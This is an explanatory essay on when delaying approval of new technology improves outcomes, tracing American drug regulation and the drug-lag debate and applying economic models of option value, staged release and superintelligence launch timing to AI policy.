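# When deliberate delay in approving new technology improves or worsens outcomes

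## What counts as delay, and the two mistakes it trades off

Regulators and manufacturers sometimes hold back a new technology to test it or to give other people time to prepare. American law forbids a company to sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have withheld finished models or released them first to a small group of users. Approval delay is the time between when a company could sell a product and when a regulator, or the company itself, allows the sale. Economists and doctors have argued about these delays in medicine for more than fifty years. People on both sides of the debate over AI rules now borrow from that argument, often without saying which kind of delay they mean.

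### The two mistakes

Whoever decides on release can make two mistakes: wrongful approval, which releases a product whose harms exceed its benefits, and wrongful delay, which holds back a product whose benefits exceed its harms. Much of the literature calls these type I and type II errors, but writers disagree about which is which, so the plain terms are safer. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a page by critics of the agency, uses type 1 for allowing a harmful drug, while *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2015) uses type II for the same mistake. "Wrongful" here describes how the product turned out and does not imply blame. An official who refuses a good drug because there is too little evidence may have decided sensibly and still have caused a wrongful delay.

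Viscusi and Zeckhauser give a simple way to weigh the two mistakes. Suppose a patient would survive with probability *s* without a drug. The drug adds *i* to that probability by treating the disease and subtracts *r* through its side effects. If a death the drug causes counts *w* times as much as a death it could have prevented, the value of taking it is *s* + *i* − *wr*, and the patient should take it whenever *i* is larger than *wr*. If a drug has a 15 percent chance of saving the patient and a 10 percent chance of killing him, taking it is a gain of five percentage points at *w* = 1 but only breaks even at *w* = 1.5.

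The two economists favour *w* = 1, which counts every death equally. Plenty of people would put *w* higher, and the arithmetic doesn't prove them wrong. The economists' other complaint doesn't depend on *w*. They suspect that the FDA in effect sets a maximum for *r* and a separate minimum for *i*, so it rejects a drug with a large risk even if the benefit is much larger. They present this as a simplified picture because it is hard to observe how the agency weighs risks against benefits.

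Fear of blame gives regulators another reason to delay. Parents whose child is killed by a drug usually learn the cause, and reporters can find them, whereas parents whose child dies for want of a drug still under review may never have heard of it. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these unnoticed deaths an "invisible graveyard". Harm from approved drugs is also easier to record. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a count of 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, of which 45 later acquired the FDA's most serious warning label and 16 left the market. Nobody can list the patients who would have lived had a drug come sooner; researchers can at best estimate their number. Manufacturers know which drugs are waiting, but the Cato Institute (2016) points out that they hesitate to speak out for fear of antagonising the agency or alarming their investors.

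Some people who worked inside the FDA describe the same pull. Henry Miller, who led its review of recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s, recalls that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling and still refused to sign: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. Miller contrasts this with the swine flu vaccine of 1976, which caused temporary paralysis in a small number of people and brought public denunciation on the officials who had approved it. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, quotes the former commissioner Alexander Schmidt to similar effect: Congress had held more hearings to criticise approvals than the agency could count. (Henninger dates the remark to 1972. Schmidt took over only in July 1973, according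 to Citeline's *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)*, so the date is probably wrong.)

These are anecdotes, mostly collected by people who think the FDA is too slow, and they don't measure how much fear of blame shifts decisions. Reviewers can also face pressure to approve drugs. An FDA oral history records that several of the agency's reviewers complained at a 1974 hearing that they had felt pressed to approve drugs they thought unsafe. And the victims of delay are sometimes visible. People with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for, and in October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. Two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs.

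The critics also claim that complaints, lawsuits and withdrawals tend to correct wrongful approvals, while wrongful delays can go unnoticed for years. That is a good reason to worry more about delay if someone can take the product back, but nobody can take back an open-weight AI model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

### How American drug approval came about

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a widely used drug for strep throat. The company checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates. No one tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and it turned out to contain diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models. Massengill broke the law only by calling the drug an "elixir",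 a word the rules reserved for drugs containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could sell the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical reviewer in August 1960, remembered that staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, for fear that someone would be "asleep at the switch".

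One of Kelsey's first files was thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. According to her account for the FDA, the application contained roughly thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies, and the chemist and pharmacologist reviewing it also found gaps. Each time the FDA found the application incomplete, the review period restarted. Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting painful nerve damage in long-term users. She asked what the drug might do to a fetus exposed for months, and Merrell, the company seeking approval, had no good answer. At the end of November 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the drug's German manufacturer was withdrawing it over a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application in March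 1962.

Thousands of children abroad had been born with missing or shortened limbs. The FDA traced 17 such births in the United States, about half of them to tablets obtained overseas and the rest to samples from Merrell. The company had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors while it was officially still under study, and some of them did not understand that it was unapproved. Kelsey received a presidential award that August. Officials rarely get public credit for holding a product back, but Kelsey did because people could see the harm the drug had caused in other countries.

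The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been working towards since hearings in 1959, which had begun with drug prices and advertising. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the 1962 amendments gave the agency 180 days to review an application and required its explicit approval, where previously a drug was approved if the agency didn't respond. They also required proof from "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies that a drug works, and informed consent from the people in those studies. Henninger notes that thalidomide was a failure of safety, yet the most far-reaching new requirement concerned efficacy. Critics soon blamed that requirement for a fall in the number of new drugs, most influentially the economist Sam Peltzman in 1974.

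### Time in trials and time in review

A company today notifies the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people. It then runs trials in three phases, usually ending with at least two controlled studies of several hundred to 3,000 patients each. After the trials, it submits an application for the agency to review. Complaints about "slow approval" often treat the trials and the review as a single delay, although the trials take far longer.

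*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs approved between 2015 and 2022. For drugs that used none of three FDA programmes for speeding up treatments of serious conditions, the median time from the start of human testing was 7.2 years to the application and 8.3 years to approval. For drugs that used at least one, the medians were 6.0 and 7.0 years. Subtracting these medians gives a rough estimate of about a year for review in both groups. Review used to take longer. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports a median review time of 26.6 months for drugs approved from 1980 until a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and 9.9 months for those approved after a further law in 2012.

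Faster review can now save only a limited amount of time. The FDA's recent voucher pilot aimed to finish reviews in one to two months, a timeline that a former head of its new-drugs office called almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). The agency has reportedly shelved the pilot, though the health department says it continues (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Even meeting the one-to-two-month target would save perhaps eight months out of seven or eight years. Saving more time requires shortening the trials, which means learning less from them. Two of the three programmes that Wong and colleagues studied can shorten trials by accepting a surrogate marker, such as a laboratory measurement, in place of the outcome patients care about.

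People can disagree about how much of the trial time counts as approval delay. Massengill thought its elixir was ready for sale after a taste test, but a careful company would run some trials even without a regulator, if only to persuade doctors and avoid lawsuits, and the FDA isn't responsible for those years. The delay is about eight years if counted from the first human test and one year if counted from the application.

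Drug lag instead measures how much later a medicine reaches patients in one country than in another. If every country is equally slow, there is no drug lag. A company can also create a lag by applying later in one country, even if the regulator there causes no delay.

### Utility prices, where "lag" means something else

An electricity or gas company usually has no local competitor, so in the United States a state commission sets its prices in a formal proceeding called a rate case. As S&P Global (2022) describes it, the commission examines the company's costs and investments, decides which were prudent, and adds a return for shareholders. The total is called the "revenue requirement". The commission divides it among households, businesses and industry, then turns each share into prices, typically a fixed monthly charge plus a charge for usage. The proceeding involves audits, written testimony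 and hearings, and generally takes eight to twelve months, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2025* (2025).

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a regulated company's costs and the change in its permitted prices, though the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Lag* defines it as the interval between rate reviews. Under either definition, it delays a price change rather than access to a new product, since customers have electricity throughout. It is therefore not evidence about whether slow approval of a technology is wise. It is relevant to AI only through the incentive it creates, since a company that cuts its costs between rate reviews keeps the savings until the next one.

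### Four forms of delay for AI

Proposals to slow the release of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, cover at least four different things.

A waiting period sets a minimum time before a developer may release a model or put it to a given use. It applies whether or not anyone learns anything during that time. The 60-day period in the 1938 drug law looked similar, but it limited how long the regulator had to object. If the regulator did not object in that time, the drug was allowed.

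A hold lasts until the model passes a test, as under the 1962 amendments, so it has no fixed end. Its value depends on how good the test is. *Certified Safe* proposes such a hold. The regulator and the developer would draw up the requirements during training, and the developer would then show by experiment that the finished model meets them. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that American practice under a White House order already amounts to a hold, because models are evaluated, withheld and re-released without anyone knowing what standard they had failed.

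Staged release gives access to successively larger groups, with a check between stages. In one common stage, trusted access, only vetted organisations may use an AI model. The early users get the benefits and run the risks, and what happens to them informs the decision about everyone else. Drug trials are somewhat similar.

Slower training postpones the model itself. It is one part of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which developers train or release more capable models. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so in the meantime people can learn only from older models or from theory, and the main gain is time for others to prepare. *Certified Safe* also proposes requiring developers to get permission before any training run above a set amount of computation, which could slow training even if that were not the aim.

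The stakes of a mistake may also differ from those in medicine. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could hold up progress across the whole economy, whereas delaying a drug harms the patients who need it. *Certified Safe* warns that releasing the wrong model could cause comparably broad harm. Both arguments concern the size of the harm, and neither shows which mistake is more likely.

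### Four questions for any delay

Judging a delay requires asking what anyone learned during it, what people went without, who bore the losses and who enjoyed the gains, and what would have happened without it. The last question, the counterfactual, is usually the hardest to answer.

These questions make the thalidomide case look a little less simple than it does in the usual account. The FDA learned a great deal during the eighteen months that it held the drug, but nearly all of it came from patients in countries where thalidomide was already on sale. Meanwhile, Americans went without a sleeping pill that was hard to overdose on, when barbiturates were easy to overdose on. Kelsey saw "a grain of truth" in Merrell's argument that such a pill could save lives. Merrell also lost two Christmas seasons, its best for sedatives. The delay benefited American families enormously, but the knowledge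 that protected them came from harm to families in Europe. If the reviewers had raised no objection, thalidomide would have gone on sale when the 60-day review period ended in about November 1960, a year before the German withdrawal. If Germany had also held the drug back, Kelsey would have had much less evidence.

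## Models of when waiting to learn is worth its cost

Economists have built formal models of choices like the FDA's over thalidomide, in which someone can act now or wait and perhaps learn more. The models differ widely on how long to wait, and much of the difference is due to their assumptions about where new knowledge comes from and whether anyone can undo a release.

### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for wilderness land, where development is permanent and the value of leaving the land alone is uncertain. Suppose a dam would be worth 20 but would drown a valley. The valley is worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances, and a survey next year will show which. Building now gains 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so an ordinary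 comparison of costs and benefits favours building at once. But someone who waits for the survey, and builds only if the valley is worthless, gains 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 10. Waiting is therefore worth 5 more than building now, minus the benefit lost by going a year without the dam. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The OECD calls this gain "quasi-option value" and gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, they might as well build now and remove it if the survey went badly. If no survey were coming, waiting a year would only delay the dam.

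### A break-even rule

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for a product awaiting release. Let *p* be the chance that the product is harmful, and *L* the loss if a harmful product goes out. Testing takes *T* months and catches a share *s* of harmful products. A good product brings its users a benefit of *b* a month. (These letters are unrelated to the ones in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's formula.)

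If a good product is worth *B* over its lifetime, releasing the product today is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. Testing it first is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *bT*) − *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Subtracting one from the other removes *B*, and delay pays if

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *T*

The left side is the harm that testing prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit that users go without.

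Take a product with a 5 percent chance of being harmful, a loss of 1,000 if it is, tests that catch 60 percent of harmful products, and a benefit of 5 a month. (The unit could be millions of dollars.) Testing prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 of expected harm. Each month costs 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 of expected benefit, so the delay is worthwhile if the tests take less than about 6.3 months. Small changes to the story move that figure a long way:

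| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Cost per month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 4.75 | 6.3 months |
| Half the harm arrives anyway through a rival's product | 15 | 4.75 | 3.2 months |
| The rival's product also supplies half the benefit | 15 | 2.38 | 6.3 months |
| A recall would limit the loss to 100 | 3 | 4.75 | 0.6 months |
| Tests catch nothing | 0 | 4.75 | Delay never pays |
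| Tests catch nothing, but new defences cut the loss by 30 percent | 15 | 4.75 | 3.2 months |

If a competitor will release a close substitute anyway, much of the benefit will arrive along with the harm, so delay forgoes less. How fast rivals catch up therefore affects both sides of the inequality. People who say that holding back is pointless because a competitor will release something similar usually count only the harm that arrives anyway.

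In this model, a delay that teaches nothing is never worthwhile, however large *L* is. The same is true of a waiting period that nobody uses. The developer might use the time to run more tests, or other people might use it to prepare. For instance, before an AI model that is good at finding software flaws goes on sale, engineers could patch the software most likely to be attacked. Such defences reduce the loss even if nobody learns anything new about the AI model. They add less when the tests are already good, because they matter only for harmful products that the tests miss. If the tests catch 60 percent of harmful products, the same defences raise the prevented harm from 30 to 36 and the break-even delay from 6.3 months to about 7.6.

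The break-even is the longest delay worth having, but the best delay can be shorter. In the original example, another month of testing is worthwhile only if it catches at least 9.5 percent more of all harmful products (4.75 divided by *pL*, which is 50). Suppose each month of testing catches 30 percent of the harmful products that earlier months missed. The first month catches 30 percent of the total, the fourth about 10 percent and the fifth about 7 percent, so the testers should stop after four months.

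The rule does not account for good products that fail real tests. If a good product has a useful life of five years and the tests wrongly reject 5 percent of good products, the break-even in the example drops from 6.3 months to about 3.5, mostly because wrongly rejected products are never approved. Deciding how strict a test should be means choosing a statistical threshold, which economists have studied mostly for drug trials.

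The inputs that most affect the result are often the hardest to estimate. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 1 percent instead of 5 gets a break-even of 1.2 months, so two people who agree on everything else, including how good the tests are, could still disagree fivefold about how long to wait.

### When knowledge arrives with time

The rule treats release as a single event. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a technology gradually. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will eventually cause a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. For AI, the paper's examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers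 damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should switch to the new technology.

As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. In the model's numerical example, the planner initially puts the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the planner's estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds the chance that the disaster strikes at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector would then be stuck and by the value of everything it would lose by being stuck. Because the chance of the disaster striking shrinks over time, sectors where little could go wrong switch first,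 and the more dangerous ones follow.

The example assumes that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

A technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly, partly because it also becomes dangerous faster. In addition, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay takes little away from the total. Discounting makes both effects very strong here. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily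 on damage that lasts forever and on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, they find that faster growth should mean faster adoption.

Private companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first adopters when it should be among the last. A tax at the same rate for every sector slows adoption but doesn't change the order. A regulatory sandbox, as the paper uses the term, can change it by letting low-damage sectors choose freely while barring high-damage sectors from using the technology until a set date. In the model, some version of this policy is provably always better than leaving companies alone, provided that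 the regulator knows roughly which sectors are dangerous. The sandbox delays particular uses without having to delay the technology's release.

All of this assumes that the planner learns at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". It fits the FDA's position on thalidomide quite well, since the evidence was coming from Europe anyway, but not that of the first country to sell the drug. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of AI without widespread adoption, but they accept that people might learn more from early use.

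### When only use will teach

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and gets a different answer. In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that the planner discovers the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts AI. Gans calls this learning by doing, in contrast to the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

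Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, also does damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 40 percent, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could never learn anything would refuse, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. Now suppose that the planner can learn from use and can withdraw the technology afterwards. Full adoption still loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 60 percent chance that the technology proves safe, in which case the second period brings a benefit of 1. That is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in advance, so trying it comes out 0.34 ahead. With these numbers it is worth trying AI up to a 49 percent chance of harm, compared with 33 percent for a planner who cannot learn. (Gans's manuscript prints the general cut-off with a minus sign where its own payoff function requires a plus. The 49 percent comes from the payoff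 function.)

If nobody can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn from its use can make partial adoption better than full adoption or none. With the same benefit and damage, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent, and would otherwise adopt everywhere at once, should start with about 59 percent of the economy. One who puts it at 35 percent, and would otherwise refuse, should start with about 46 percent. At 40 percent, the expected losses outweigh the value of learning, and the planner should not adopt. Lab learning doesn't change first-period adoption if adoption is reversible, but it gives optimists a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

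So the dispute is largely about how much can be learned about a harm before release, which varies from harm to harm. Gans thinks lab learning works where a product behaves the same way in a test as in the world, as with medicines and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response, so delay mostly postpones learning about those harms. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder but eventually give them new ways to learn, and a short trial could easily pick up only the first effect. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

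In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for small experiments, rather than release to everyone at once, to reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. The break-even rule helps show when that would work. Suppose a developer gives a product to 10 percent of users during the test period, and harm and benefit are both proportional to the number of users. The delay then prevents 10 percent less harm and forgoes 10 percent less benefit, so the break-even stays at 6.3 months. Staged release therefore changes the break-even only if early users reveal something that a laboratory would miss. If the laboratory would catch no harmful products and early users would reveal 60 percent of them, a delay that could never be worthwhile with laboratory testing alone becomes worthwhile with staged release.

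That calculation fails if a few users can do most of the damage. One group using an AI model to make a biological weapon could cause the full loss during the first stage. The calculation also fails for open-weight models, because early users can pass them on.

Gans also considers spending on defences that limit the damage from a technology. These defences make learning by doing less harmful, but they also make what is learned less valuable, because there is less harm left to avoid. In the model, the second effect is larger when adoption is reversible, so a planner who invests heavily in defences has less reason to adopt early in order to learn. When adoption is irreversible and learning comes from the laboratory, defences instead reduce the reason to wait.

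### Approval as a stopping problem

Evidence about a drug arrives gradually, and at every point the reviewer can approve the drug or ask for more evidence, so the length of the delay isn't set in advance. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Carpenter (2004) uses it in *Protection without Capture* to explain how an agency such as the FDA behaves.

In the model, each drug has a fixed danger, meaning the rate at which it would harm patients, and the agency doesn't know what it is. The agency watches harm accumulate in trials. The total after time *t* is the danger multiplied by *t*, plus random noise. The agency starts by assuming that the drug is about as dangerous as the average drug and shifts towards the observed rate as evidence builds up. Its remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, is

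1 / (1/*v* + *t*/*n*)

where *v* is the uncertainty at the start and *n* measures how noisy the trials are. If both equal 1, the uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 after one unit of time, to 1/3 after two and to 1/4 after three. The early evidence teaches the most.

The agency's best policy is to approve the drug the first time its estimated danger drops below a moving barrier. If there were nothing left to learn, the barrier would equal the payoff from approval. While useful evidence is still arriving, the barrier is lower because waiting has option value, so the agency holds back some drugs whose estimated danger is already below that payoff. The barrier rises towards the payoff as uncertainty shrinks. Immediate approvals almost never happen in this model. Some drugs never cross the barrier, so the agency in effect rejects them without formally doing so.

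Carpenter also finds that companies with many past applications get faster decisions, because the agency starts out less uncertain about them. Up to a point, this is true even of companies with worse-than-average safety records. Waiting therefore hurts new companies most, and they are also less likely to have the money to survive a long review.

In Carpenter's model, "best" means best for the agency, which is protecting its reputation. Approval counts as irreversible because a later recall wouldn't restore that reputation, even if it saved most of the patients. The benefits to patients count only through political pressure, which grows with the number of sufferers and the number of people willing to lobby for them. If a recall would stop most of the harm, the public would gain little from more testing, but the agency would still have a strong reason to wait. This is a formal version of the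 fear of blame that Miller described in the insulin review. If patients are well organised, however, the agency may approve a drug too soon.

*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) extends the model to an agency that earns a reward for deciding by a certain date. In the model, the deadline shortens reviews but leads to more wrongful approvals, and their number can rise much faster than the reward. Under many conditions, the deadline also makes review times less predictable. These predictions can be checked against the FDA's experience with deadlines.

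### The timing of advanced AI

Some recent models concern the release of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, where a mistake could kill everyone. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching such a system against the background risk that humanity runs each year without it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of a good launch by more than that year's background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

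In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) works through the selfish version in detail, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has roughly 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could allow medicine to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of human extinction was below 97 percent.

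The more interesting case is the one where waiting makes the launch safer. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *k* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *k*) / (*m* + *r*)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk at launch is about 19 percent, and reaching it from a starting risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk falls to about 3 percent, which takes only 3.9 years to reach. If it removes just 1 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 69 percent, so a system with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone should launch at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk and people are dying in the meantime.

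The recommended wait is this short mostly because of two assumptions. One is the enormous gain in lifespan. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the same formula, with a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, would give a wait of about 19 years instead of 9.4. The other assumption is that future generations don't count. For humanity as a whole, the risk of waiting is the yearly chance of some other catastrophe, which is presumably much lower than one person's yearly chance of dying. If that chance were one in a thousand, Binder's rule would give a wait of about 38 years, by which time the starting risk of 50 percent would have fallen below 1 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his own 2003 article, which argued that very long delays can be right, in theory, if they make human extinction less likely.

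If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, a system with a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 1 percent a year should be launched after 29 years instead of at once. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly people stop valuing extra consumption, and it rises sharply if AI also reduces deaths.

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety work vary. Researchers learn slowly while they have only older systems to study. Once they have the new system itself, they make a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns. In one version, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent a year for the next year, at 5 percent for five years after that, and then at 2 percent. For starting risks of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and for 80 percent or more it is 6.3 years. Many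 of the pauses listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points where Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down, so the exact lengths mean very little. The general advice, to hurry towards the capability and pause just before using it, depends on that burst of progress being real, which is plausible.

A further version lets test results decide the launch date. Nobody knows at the start how risky the system is, and it undergoes a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a given test 30 percent of the time. Depending on the scenario, testing makes the average wait anywhere from two years shorter to almost two years longer. People are better off on average in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4 percent. The gain comes from launching earlier after good results and later after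 bad ones, which a fixed waiting period doesn't allow. It disappears if the people in charge would launch on the same date whatever the tests found.

Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could also advance suddenly when it ended.

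Bostrom finds the fewest of these problems when a leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts any developer's current lead at a few months at most, so even a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals to stop as well.

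## Comparing countries and periods in the American drug lag

Applying the break-even rule requires estimates of the harm a delay prevents and the benefit lost to it. The 1962 drug law gave researchers a chance to estimate both for a whole industry. Some compared the United States before and after the law, while others compared it with Britain, where doctors practised similar medicine under looser rules. Much of the argument about slow drug approval still draws on these studies from the 1970s.

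### New drugs before and after 1962

From 1950 to 1961 the FDA approved an average of 43 new drugs a year, and from 1962 to 1970 it approved an average of 16. These averages come from the yearly counts in Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) and include only molecules that nobody had sold before, excluding new salts of old drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law.

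Peltzman assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, linking the number of new drugs each year to the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals, spending on doctors, and how many new drugs had already come out. The equation accounted for about 80 percent of the yearly variation in new drugs. He used it to predict the number of new drugs in each year after 1962. The actual number was less than half of the prediction, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

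That last step is the weak one, because the shortfall includes the effect of any other change after 1962 that the equation leaves out. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, argued that companies had used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s and were waiting for new basic science. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), quote the economist Stanley Lebergott, who told Congress that risky new drugs would have become rarer even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

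Critics also point out that the decline began before the law. The FDA approved 56 new drugs in 1959, 36 in 1961 and 26 in 1962, and Congress passed the law only late in 1962. The fall up to 1961 is weak evidence of a lasting decline, since the count varied a lot from year to year and had been as low as 32 in 1958. The 1962 figure is harder to attribute to the law, although thalidomide was in the news that summer and may have made reviewers more careful. But in the eight years after 1962 the count never rose above 19, far below the earlier range.

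Schmidt also pointed out that England, France and West Germany saw fewer new drugs in the 1960s. Grabowski replies that those countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide. A drug that American rules made unprofitable to develop might also never reach Europe. So the foreign declines don't rule out the American law as a cause, but they do suggest that there were other causes too. Grabowski concludes that Peltzman's estimate is too high by an unknown amount.

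The FDA said that most of the missing drugs would have added little to existing treatments. Between 1971 and 1974 it produced four lists of important new drugs, which differ widely. For 1959, one list has 21 important drugs and another has 4. But from 1950–61 to 1963–70, the yearly number of important drugs fell by only 17 to 32 percent, depending on the list, while the yearly number of all new drugs fell by about two-thirds. This supports the FDA's claim, though the agency drew up the lists while it was defending itself.

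Peltzman's evidence suggested that the law kept out more than trivial drugs. If only trivial drugs had disappeared, the remaining ones should have sold better on average, but a typical new drug captured about a tenth of 1 percent of prescriptions both before and after the law. Ratings by hospitals and other experts also suggested that at most about 10 percent of the earlier drugs were ineffective, so keeping out ineffective drugs could explain only a small part of the fall in new drugs. However, sales are a rough guide to medical value, because the tenth sedative on the market can easily outsell the only treatment for a rare disease.

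### Putting a price on the missing drugs

Peltzman valued the loss using consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would pay for something minus what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $30 for a drug and gets it for $10 has a surplus of $20, which is lost if the drug never appears. Peltzman estimated how much of the new drugs people would buy at each price, before and after the law, and treated the difference in surplus as the cost of having fewer new drugs.

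He used a similar method for the benefits. He assumed that doctors and patients at first overrate an ineffective drug and buy less of it as they learn, so early purchases include some wasted money that the law could save. His yearly totals were:

| Effect of the law | Value to consumers |
|---|---|
| Fewer new drugs | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | Gain of under $100 million |
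| Higher prices for existing drugs, which faced less competition | Loss of $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of $250–350 million |

The net loss was about 6 percent of all drug sales, comparable to a 6 percent tax on medicines whose revenue was wasted.

If the law caused only half of the decline, the net loss is $75–125 million, assuming that the losses shrink in proportion and the gain stays at $100 million. If it caused a quarter, the gains and losses roughly cancel. So Peltzman could have wrongly blamed the law for a good deal of the decline and still have been right that consumers lost, as long as the rest of the method holds.

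The economist James Jondrow had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, estimating that benefits were 2.24 times costs. He and Peltzman found similar rates of ineffective drugs, and their results differ mainly because Jondrow counted no loss from effective drugs that never appeared. Grabowski therefore thinks the cause of the decline matters more than the details of the valuation, and this seems right.

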